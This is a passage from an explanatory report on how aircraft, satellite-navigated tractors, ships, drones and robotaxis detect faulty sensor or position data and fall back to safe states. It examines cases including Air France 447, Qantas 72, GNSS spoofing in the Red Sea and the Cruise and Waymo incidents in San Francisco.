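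Voting cannot solve the problem either. If all three probes ice up equally, their readings agree, and the median is as wrong as each of them. So besides comparing the three speeds, the A330's computers monitored the value they had chosen and stopped relying on it if it fell by more than 30 knots in one second. An airliner in cruise hardly ever slows that quickly, so such a fall suggests a false reading even if all the sensors agree. A slow error shared by all three would pass both checks.

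On Flight 447 the computers rejected the false speeds. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine power. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls changed from "normal law", which prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", in which a warning sounds but the pilot can still stall it. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system reacted as designed. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, it was fail-degraded, because it kept carrying out the pilots' commands but with less protection.

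People knew about the icing problem before the accident. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had begun modifying the probes but had not yet reached this aircraft. The European regulator had recognised how serious the problem was but decided not to require the change.

### What the pilots knew and how long they had

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so two co-pilots took over at night, in cloud and light turbulence. The table lists the main events from BEA's reconstruction.

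| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The co-pilot who is not flying says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agree again |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft already stalled |
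| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The pilots recognised the symptom within 11 seconds but did not connect it with the right procedure, so detecting the bad data was not the main failure. The procedure starts with memorised settings for engine power and pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon), then gives more exact figures in a table. Gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the aircraft measure pitch, and ice in a probe cannot affect them. A pilot who sets a suitable pitch and power can fly safely without knowing the speed or why the speed display has failed.

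The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, although about 2.5 degrees had been enough before. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose for a while. But the aircraft had climbed and lost speed, and when the stall warning returned, he raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

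The displays may have encouraged the first pull. The computer uses airspeed to correct the pressure reading from which it calculates altitude, so a blocked probe also disturbs the altitude display. In conditions like these, the displayed altitude drops by about 300 feet, and the aircraft briefly appears to be descending. A pilot who sees this might raise the nose to return to the right altitude. The ice therefore corrupted several indications at once, and a pilot comparing them would have seen some that appeared to confirm one another.

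The stall warning was confusing too. It sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

The two pilots' ability does not fully explain the accident. Both had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, though according to AVweb the report criticised the lack of training for doing this by hand at high altitude. BEA also compared 17 similar events, in which crews found the situation hard to analyse, rarely used the procedure and often thought the stall warning made no sense. Some controlled pitch and power before doing anything else. Those crews survived, so this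 kind of handover usually ended safely, but it depended more on improvisation than on the written procedure.

### Three crews with the same fault

The Qantas failures are a better test of what a crew needs, because three crews faced the same fault with different information. Switching off the air data from unit 1 would have removed the danger on each flight.

In September 2006, the crew faced continual warnings for about half an hour before they noticed a weak, flickering fault light and switched the air data off. In October 2008, no such light came on. The ATSB says it was not reasonable to expect the crew to find the right switch in the two minutes before the first dive, because no message told them to use it and they had no reason to suspect a threat to the flight controls. Airbus then issued a procedure linked to a fault message that the unit did produce in this failure. When the fault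 occurred again in December 2008, the crew switched off the air data within 28 seconds.

Three flights are a small sample, and the last crew knew about the recent accident, but the improvement is large. That crew did not need to understand the failure any better than the earlier crews had, because they had one recognisable message and one action to take. BEA similarly says that a crew can be expected to deal with a sudden anomaly only if its signs are noticeable and credible, the first actions have been rehearsed until they are automatic, and nothing else on the displays suggests a different response. The last condition was far from met on Flight 447.

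A machine could also make the handover less sudden. On Flight 447, engine power stayed at its last setting after the automatic control disconnected, until a pilot changed it. The computers could similarly hold the last steady pitch and keep the wings level for a minute or two while warning the crew that the speed readings were unreliable. All three readings on Flight 447 matched again after about a minute, so such a hold might have lasted until the ice cleared. It would not be safe indefinitely, because the right pitch depends on weight and altitude, and a storm can disturb the aircraft. But it could have given the two pilots at 35,000 feet some time before they had to take over, much as a driverless car can often wait at the roadside for a remote helper.

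### The A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces NTSB text, describes smooth air and clear weather. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

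Suspicion fell on one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control pitch and roll. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported within a week that the airline had replaced ELAC 2 and put the aircraft back into service. At that stage the problem looked like an ordinary fault in one part.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The company asked airlines to take immediate precautions, and European and US regulators issued emergency directives. About 6,000 aircraft might be affected, according to *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025). Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* explains that the remedy was to return to an older version of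 the ELAC. For many aircraft, this meant changing only the software. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that soon fewer than 100 of the 6,000 still needed the work, and that most US airlines avoided serious disruption.

Airbus claimed less than many headlines suggested. It said that radiation can corrupt the data, but not that this happened on Flight 1230. According to Astronomy, the directive calls the ELAC malfunction a probable contributing factor, based on a preliminary assessment. The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 29 January 2026, describes the upset, but the agency has not published a final finding on the cause. A neutron leaves no mark for investigators to find, so the NTSB may end up no more certain than the ATSB was about Flight 72.

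University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) quotes researchers at the Surrey Space Centre calling the upset "uncannily similar" to the one on Qantas 72. The symptoms were alike, but the comparison adds little support to the radiation theory, because investigators never established that radiation played a part in the Qantas case. The faults also seem to have been in different places. On the A330, a sensor unit sent bad data that a flawed filter let through, whereas on the A320 the suspect is the flight-control computer. The ATSB noted in 2011 that the A320 processed angle of attack differently and did not have the A330's problem.

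Returning to the older version was a sensible precaution even with the cause unsettled. It would remove the problem whether the newer version was more vulnerable to radiation or had some other defect, and would fail only if the older version had the same weakness or the weakness had nothing to do with the ELAC. Airbus and the regulators could also act while the aircraft were on the ground, where an airliner does have a safe state. A delay at the gate costs money, but it is far less dangerous than shutting down a computer in flight.

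### What each defence achieved

The table compares the three defences on each flight.

| Flight | Redundancy | Filtering | Handover to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Two sensor units stayed correct, but all the primary computers had the same gap | Blocked almost all the spikes and let through a few that caused two dives | The crew landed safely, but did not know how to prevent the second dive |
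| Air France 447 | Ice blocked probes of the same type together | Removed the false speeds from the flight controls | The crew lost control within about a minute |
| JetBlue 1230 | A second computer probably took over | Unknown until the NTSB establishes what failed | The autopilot probably corrected the dive before the pilots had to |

The last entry is uncertain because accounts differ. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, based on preliminary information from the US authorities, says the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. In Astronomy's account of the directive, the crew regained control. BEA's version is more specific and fits a loss of only 100 feet.

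BEA also says that the dive probably happened during a switchover between ELACs. If so, the spare computer worked, but switching to it was hazardous. The other two aircraft also got into trouble during a change, Qantas 72 when it returned from a stored value to live data, and Air France 447 when control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. A designer who tests only normal operation and the fallback can miss all three problems, so ATSB's advice to examine changes of mode applies well beyond one filter.

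Filtering depends less on knowing the cause than the other two defences do, but whether it works still depends on how many sensors are wrong. When Airbus designed the A330, it knew that if two units gave similar wrong angles of attack, the computers would reject the correct one, but it considered two such failures at once extremely improbable. That assumption is reasonable for independent faults, but not for ice on identical probes or an intruder who can reach more than one unit.

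Comparing different kinds of measurement gives more protection. In level flight, the angle of attack is roughly the same as the pitch. If the pitch is 2.3 degrees and the angle of attack is really 50.6 degrees, the aircraft must be descending at about 48 degrees, and the altimeter would show that immediately. The ATSB lists a check of angle of attack against pitch among the features that could have prevented the dives. This check can work even when most of the angle-of-attack sensors are wrong, but it needs a sound measurement of pitch. Similarly, an aircraft that loses its satellite position can use its inertial units for a time.

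Every extra check also adds software that can fail in a new way. The ATSB warns that designers have to weigh a feature's benefit against its added complexity. One example is the 1.2-second memory in the A330's filter, which was meant to protect the aircraft from bad data.

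## Satellite navigation failures: interference, receiver faults and solar storms

On Qantas Flight 72, one unit on one aircraft produced bad data, while the other two units were correct. Satellite navigation, however, can fail for every aircraft, ship and tractor in a region at once. Carrying three receivers does not prevent this, because all three depend on the same satellites. A receiver calculates its position and the exact time by comparing signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very faint when they arrive, so other radio transmissions can easily disturb them. Solar activity, which Airbus suspected of corrupting a flight computer, can also disturb them as they pass through the upper atmosphere.

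### Four causes and their signs

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position or time. A receiver can also malfunction, and a solar storm can fill the upper atmosphere with charged particles that scatter and weaken the signals.

*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, warns crews that no cockpit alert identifies the kind of interference. Jamming is usually obvious because the position disappears at once. Spoofing is more dangerous because the display still shows a position that looks valid.

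| Cause | What the vehicle's crew or computer sees | Who else has the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The position disappears, usually at once | Everyone within range of the transmitter |
| Spoofing | The position, speed or clock is wrong but looks valid | Many others in the same area |
| Receiver fault | The position is missing or wrong on one receiver | Nobody, and the fault stays with the vehicle when it moves on |
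| Solar storm | The signal comes and goes, and accuracy falls | Users across a whole continent or more |

Comparing satellite data with other measurements can reveal spoofing. EASA (2026) lists signs such as disagreements between navigation positions, clock shifts and abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed. For example, an aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots and a 30-knot tailwind should have a ground speed of 480 knots. If the satellite data shows 300 knots, at least one of the measurements is wrong.

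The signs of jamming and spoofing overlap. EASA has seen jamming produce side effects that look like spoofing and vice versa, so its bulletin treats both as suspected causes "regardless of their actual cause". Jamming also commonly comes before spoofing, according to a crew guide by the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an industry group.

The last column of the table is often more useful than the middle one, but a single vehicle cannot fill it in. EASA does so using the position reports that aircraft broadcast, which include an accuracy grade from 0 to 11. It suspects jamming when several aircraft in one area report poor grades after reporting good ones earlier in the same flight. The earlier good grades rule out receivers that were defective from the start. To detect spoofing, EASA looks for aircraft whose reported positions imply an impossible speed. The jamming test alone would not distinguish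 a jammer from a solar storm, which also affects many aircraft at once, but space-weather services can usually say whether a storm is under way.

### How often aircraft lose their position

The airline association IATA collects data from aircraft recorders. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 30.9 in 2022, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise. Recorders log a loss whatever its cause, so these figures include some faults and solar effects as well as jamming. They exclude spoofing in which the receiver keeps producing a position.

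Crews' and airlines' reports of interference have risen faster than the recorded rate of signal loss. According to IATA (2026), reported jamming was 67 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported spoofing was 193 percent higher. The recorded rate of signal loss rose 43 percent over the same period. Part of the gap may be because crews have learned what to report, but the growth in spoofing is too large to dismiss as better reporting.

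The affected area is also spreading. EASA's list for the week to 25 November 2026 has 43 affected airspace regions, with Ankara first and others as far apart as Yangon, Helsinki and Mogadishu. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports that signal loss has increased significantly since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. Most of the interference that seriously affects airliners is not aimed at them, and IATA names military forces as the largest source.

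### Terrain warnings that are usually false

A false position affects more than the map display. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists automatic brakes, data links with controllers and the terrain warning system among the equipment that interference can degrade. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground and alerts the pilots to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit it, so a wrong position makes the system check the wrong terrain.

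*Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) reports that a terrain alarm sounded on an American Airlines Boeing 777 flying over Pakistan at 32,000 feet in March 2024. The alarm was false, because no mountain on Earth is that high. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 8,896 reports of terrain-system events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 14 a day.

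Obeying a false terrain warning has risks. EASA says some crews have climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers, and that the terrain warning takes priority over alerts about other aircraft. But ignoring a real warning can kill everyone on board. If a needless climb does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real warning does 10,000, the crew should climb whenever the chance that the warning is real exceeds 1 in 10,000. Even if 999 of every 1,000 warnings on a route are false, that chance is 1 in 1,000, so the crew should still climb.

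At 32,000 feet the chance of hitting terrain is zero, and pilots can confirm their height with an altimeter that measures air pressure and works without satellites. Crews therefore have good reason to dismiss a terrain warning in cruise and to obey one near the ground. But a pilot who has correctly dismissed 50 warnings over flat sea or at high altitude may hesitate at the 51st, on descent towards an airport among hills, when there may be only seconds to climb. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), which summarises advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the effects on pilots. Operators at the Saudi refinery had similarly learned to clear a daily alert about key switches, although the alert was correct.

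The false warnings can also continue after the interference ends. According to the GPS Spoofing Workgroup, the terrain warning system does not work properly after spoofing, even if good signals return. An aircraft that was spoofed in cruise may therefore arrive with a system that gives false warnings or, as IATA notes, no warning at all.

The workgroup's guide suggests switching off the look-ahead terrain function at cruising altitude, where its alarms carry no information, if the airline has approved the procedure. The crew must then remember to switch it back on before descending. IATA also recommends a ground-based warning system that compares the aircraft's pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude and alerts the controller. This system does not use satellite data, so it can still help when pilots no longer trust the cockpit alarm.

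### What crews do instead

EASA's separate recommendations for jamming and spoofing both begin with checking the aircraft's position by other means, so a crew can start before it knows which of the two it faces. These means include radio beacons that give direction (VOR) or distance (DME), and the instrument landing system, which guides an aircraft to a runway by radio beams. Controllers with radar can also tell a crew where it is and which heading to fly. IATA advises crews to check their location with air traffic control before they try to troubleshoot.

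For spoofing, EASA adds that crews should compare satellite time with another clock and follow the aircraft manufacturer's instructions. The workgroup's guide suggests removing GPS from the flight computer's inputs and setting the aircraft clock to run on its own. Before departure, airlines should check that backup equipment works and does not depend on satellites, and plan fuel for longer approaches. Nothing in EASA's bulletin is mandatory. In the United States, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), a report by federal auditors at the GAO, found that the FAA had more to do.

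After landing, maintenance staff have to rule out a broken receiver. IATA asks airlines to do this before reporting interference to the radio frequency regulator, which would otherwise search for a transmitter that does not exist.

An air ambulance crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 shows that switching to other navigation methods does not always keep a crew safe. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* draws on the preliminary report by US investigators. Just after midnight, during military jamming, the pilots told the controller they had lost GPS and asked for a heading. Three other crews also reported losing GPS, which made a receiver fault unlikely. At 12:05 the controller's supervisor asked the military to stop jamming, and normal position data returned two minutes later. At 12:08 the pilots reported seeing their destination, and the controller cleared them for a visual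 approach. The military was then told it could resume jamming. At 12:15 the aircraft hit a ridge, killing all four people on board.

Investigators have not determined the cause of the crash. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) quotes a retired airline pilot who says that losing GPS should not mean losing the aircraft, and who asks why anyone able to see the runway would fly into a mountain. One possible answer is that the night had no moon, and pilots can see a lit town in conditions that hide an unlit ridge. Visual navigation can replace GPS only when there is enough light to see the terrain.

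### How long inertial navigation lasts

Airliners also carry inertial navigation systems, which need no outside signal and so can't be jammed by radio. An inertial system starts from a known position, measures every acceleration and turn, and adds them up to calculate where the aircraft has gone. Small measurement errors also add up, so the calculated position drifts further from the true one until something corrects it.

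Appendix G to Part 121 of the US aviation regulations requires an airliner's position error to grow by no more than 2 nautical miles per hour on 95 percent of flights lasting up to ten hours. An aircraft that just meets this standard and loses its satellites over the ocean will probably be within 4 nautical miles of its calculated position after two hours.

How long it can carry on depends on the room it has. Suppose errors are equally likely in every direction and follow the usual bell curve. After *t* hours, the chance that the aircraft is more than *m* nautical miles from its calculated position is then

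P = 0.05^((m/2t)²)

With 10 nautical miles of room, the risk is only about 1 in 4,100 after three hours, but rises to about 1 in 108 after four and 1 in 20 after five.

Handing over to another method also has drawbacks, such as a longer route or more work for a controller. If leaving the safe area is 1,000 times as bad as handing over, the crew should hand over once the chance of leaving it reaches 1 in 1,000. The table shows when the chance reaches that level for four illustrative margins.

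| Room for error | Chance of exceeding it reaches 1 in 1,000 | Chance reaches 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles (wide ocean route) | 3 hours 18 minutes | 5 hours |
| 2 nautical miles (route over land) | 40 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 nautical mile (near an airport) | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.3 nautical miles (final approach) | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

These times depend more on the size of the safe area than on exactly how bad each outcome is. If leaving the safe area were 10,000 times as bad as handing over, the ocean figure would fall only to 2 hours 51 minutes. Real systems can also fail in ways that the bell curve leaves out, so a cautious airline would use shorter times.

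In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An inertial system easily stays accurate enough for that long over the ocean, and just barely does on a route over land. It is not accurate enough near an airport, where the crew needs radio aids or a controller. Each reliable fix from a beacon or radar removes most of the accumulated error, which then starts to build again.

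The error in the inertial position may also have begun earlier than the crew thinks. Many aircraft continually correct this position with satellite data, and EASA lists errors in the combined position among the signs of spoofing. If false data have already shifted it, any later drift starts from the wrong place. The workgroup's guide therefore instructs crews to deselect the combined mode, which works best before they enter an affected area.

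### The solar storm of May 2024

The strongest solar storm in over two decades reached Earth from 10 to 12 May 2024, during planting season in the American Midwest. Many farmers there use tractors that steer themselves by satellite. A tractor planting corn has almost no room for error, although it can stop. To place seed precisely, the tractors use a correction called real-time kinematic (RTK), which comes from a receiver at a fixed, known point nearby. The correction assumes that the signals reaching both receivers have passed through similar atmospheric conditions, but a storm can make those conditions vary sharply over short distances.

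In John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*, a company manager compares the satellite signal to a metronome's beat, which can get lost in a "fog" of charged particles. A meteorologist quoted in FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops* had heard from North Dakota farmers whose tractors were 10 feet off and driving in circles. One farmer quoted by Agriculture Dive needed accuracy of one inch.

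Many farmers stopped planting during the solar storm. A Nebraska farmer told 404 Media that tractors were standing at the ends of the fields (*Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*). Construction Equipment's *Solar Activity Knocks Out GPS* reports that a dealer serving Kansas and Nebraska advised customers to turn RTK off. The dealer also warned that anyone who had planted with inaccurate positions would have trouble at harvest, because the crop rows would not match the recorded positions that machines rely on.

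Stopping was the right default for a tractor whatever the cause. A jammed signal, a broken receiver and a solar storm would all have put the seed in the wrong place, and a parked tractor harms nobody. But stopping delayed planting, which farmers were trying to finish by about 15 May. Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, initially estimated US production losses at $500 million. He calls this conservative, but it comes from a model of delayed corn planting based on assumptions about typical farms, not a count of losses.

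Farmers needed to know the cause to decide how long to wait. A storm usually passes within days, so they could leave the tractor alone and try again later. A broken receiver would have needed a repair, and waiting would have wasted good weather. The farmers could recognise the storm without a diagnostic tool because the northern lights were overhead and their neighbours' tractors had stopped too. Those whose planting did not need one-inch accuracy could also steer by hand.

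### MSC Antonia in the Red Sea

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, close to the Saudi port of Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. The grounding and the interference in the region at the time are both certain. EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), the EU's naval mission there, told the industry on 16 May that several ships had reported GPS disruption lasting hours, which forced them to rely on backup methods. A shipping analyst pointed out in The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) that the ship's broadcast track was also erratic.

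Two maritime data companies went further. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward thought spoofing was the likely cause. Two days later, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported that Pole Star Global's vice-president said fake signals had given the crew a wrong position. The article calls this jamming, although fake signals are spoofing. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the owner, MSC, has not publicly confirmed that spoofing was the cause. The shipping association BIMCO writes only that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing.

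BIMCO's caution is justified. The broadcast track comes from the ship's satellite receiver, so an erratic track shows that the receiver's data were wrong, but not that the officers believed them. Many other ships in the Red Sea had erratic tracks that month without running aground, so the track alone is weak evidence that spoofing, rather than a steering failure or an ordinary mistake, caused the grounding. The ship's voyage recorder, which normally stores radar images and conversations on the bridge, could show which position the officers were using and whether they had noticed a problem.

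The size of an error also affects how easily a crew will notice it. Windward found that false jumps in ships' positions averaged 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, and any officer would recognise an error that large. An error of a few hundred metres is much harder to notice but can still put a ship on a shoal.

Officers can check a ship's position without satellites by measuring the range and bearing of the coast by radar, taking bearings on lighthouses and comparing the depth under the keel with the chart. Without such checks, they can estimate their position from speed and heading, but a current carries the ship sideways without their knowing. With 2 nautical miles of clear water on that side, an undetected 1-knot current could put the ship aground in two hours. Slowing down gives officers more time for each radar fix but does not reduce the effect of the current. In water shallow enough,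 they can stop the ship by anchoring.

Waiting at anchor would have delayed the MSC ship by some hours. JCtrans' *MSC Container Ship Crosses Bab el-Mandeb for First Time in 18 Months* (2025), citing Lloyd's List, reports that 46 containers were lost and another 305 damaged in the grounding. When a ship is near a shoal and the ships around it are all reporting bad positions, a master who cannot confirm the position by radar should therefore stop early, whether the cause is spoofing or a faulty receiver.

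### Return to base as a drone default

Many small drones fly back to their take-off point if they lose the radio link to the pilot. This works well when only the link has failed. But interference can cut off the link and satellite positioning together, and without a position the drone cannot determine which way to fly.

A false position is worse than no position. Suppose a drone is 1,000 metres east of its base, but its receiver puts it 1,300 metres east. The drone flies 1,300 metres west, until the reading matches the base, and lands 300 metres past it, perhaps on a road, while its computer records a successful return.

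Inertial sensors can help only briefly. If a small drone's estimate of which way is down is off by a tenth of a degree, its navigation system counts a little of the pull of gravity as forward acceleration, about 0.017 metres per second squared. The position error is half the acceleration times the square of the time, which is less than a metre after 10 seconds, 31 metres after one minute and 770 metres after five. At 10 metres per second, the drone needs 100 seconds to fly 1,000 metres, by which time the error is about 86 metres. That is close enough for the pilot to see the drone and take over, but not for an automatic landing. Other sensor errors and a longer flight would increase the error, while a camera that tracks the ground would reduce it.

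The drone's default action should depend on which information is still sound. If the control link fails and the satellite position agrees with the inertial sensors, the drone can return. If satellite positioning fails and the link works, the pilot can fly it back by sight or video. If both fail, a drone that is a minute or so from its base could head back using its inertial sensors and compass, and one further away should usually land where it is, slowly, using its cameras to check for people below. Hovering gives the signals time to return, but only until the battery runs low, and without a position fix the wind may carry the drone away.

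If a drone lands on the spot by default, someone could also force it down where it should not land by interfering with its satellite navigation. Operators can reduce the harm by planning routes over open ground, which helps just as much when a receiver breaks.

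## Robotaxis in San Francisco: stopping and asking for help

Unlike an airliner, a driverless taxi can usually stop within seconds and wait while a remote operator works out what to do. Two incidents in San Francisco tested this approach. In October 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then started moving with her underneath it. In December 2025, Waymo cars stood at dark traffic lights during a power cut, waiting for remote staff to respond.

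### What counts as a safe state for a car

The industry calls a driverless car's safe state the minimal risk condition. California's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Department of Motor Vehicles regulation, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car should stop, so a car standing in the middle of a junction arguably meets it, just as one parked at the kerb does.

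Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the risk need not be the lowest available. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry standard to include a minimum requirement. In his view, a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, which still relies on a person as backup.

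Cruise ranked its several kinds of stop by how much the car could still do. With a minor malfunction, the car finished its trip or its shift. With a more serious one, it pulled over. If it had lost all its main driving functions, it braked quickly and stopped in its lane. This ranking suits faults inside the car, since self-tests can show which parts still work. After a collision, the safest stop also depends on what is around and under the car. Cruise therefore had a separate rule for collisions, under which the car made an emergency stop or pulled over depending on how severe the collision appeared.

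### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm, a woman crossing a street against the pedestrian signal stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent reviewed the Cruise car's data, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of the review with a state regulator. The table combines the review's findings with Koopman's timeline.

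| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software detects something in the way and sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a collision on the car's side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again in order to pull over |
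| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

After its first stop, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel mismatch had not stopped it.

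The experts disagree about the first impact. Exponent thinks the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman, using Exponent's own data, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. At 18.4 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 14 feet to stop. That leaves a margin of about 7 feet, which the car covers in just over a quarter of a second. The experts agree about what followed. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

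The software inferred the collision's location from what it had been tracking just before the impact. At that moment the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The leg was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It rated a side collision as less severe and chose to pull over to the outermost lane.

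The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The car was not in a degraded state beforehand. Koopman calls the cause a functional insufficiency, meaning the parts worked as designed but the design could not cope with the situation. Self-tests check for broken parts, so they are unlikely to detect this kind of problem.

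### Why pulling over was the wrong default

After a collision, Cruise's software took the precaution of treating anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a person, even if it could not identify it. Its trouble recognizing the woman therefore did not affect what the car did next. But the software had no similar precaution for uncertainty about her location, so it acted on its best guess, which was wrong.

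As with a terrain warning, the right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If moving with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for another minute, the robotaxi should stay stopped whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 1,000. If another car has clipped the robotaxi's mirror and driven on, that chance is practically zero, and pulling over is sensible. If the robotaxi has hit something the size of a person and its sensors can no longer detect that object, the chance is far higher than 1 in 1,000.

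Waiting would also have provided better information almost immediately. One member of Cruise's remote staff described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, despite public pressure to keep traffic moving. He suspects this pressure influenced the design, because Cruise cars had earlier been heavily criticized for blocking streets.

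The check that ended the dragging classified the wheel mismatch as a malfunction in the car and stopped the car, without checking for a person. Stopping was right despite the wrong diagnosis, because the car should also have stopped if a wheel had really been failing.

On 24 October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the pullover had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian", and that Cruise had not disclosed it at a meeting the day after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video, that internet problems had probably kept the officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

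### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

The second incident began with a substation fire. At one point it left 130,000 customers without power (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

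But sometimes a car's software asked remote staff to confirm that the car could cross, and the car stood still until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The staff give advice, which the software can reject, but do not steer or brake.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or sending them back to depots. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

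Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, since there were fewer cars than that in the area. Waymo says that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights and that some cars may only have been waiting in traffic.

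After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. These figures understate the disruption because they count a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Waymo's representatives declined to tell a city hearing how long cars had obstructed traffic. According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars obstructed fire crews called to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

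Several outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile service and cut the cars off from the staff. Smith suggested that as one possibility. The other was that the cars had sent more requests than the staff could answer, and that the overload was handled poorly. Waymo's filing supports the second explanation, because it describes late answers rather than a lost connection.

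### A worked example of the queue

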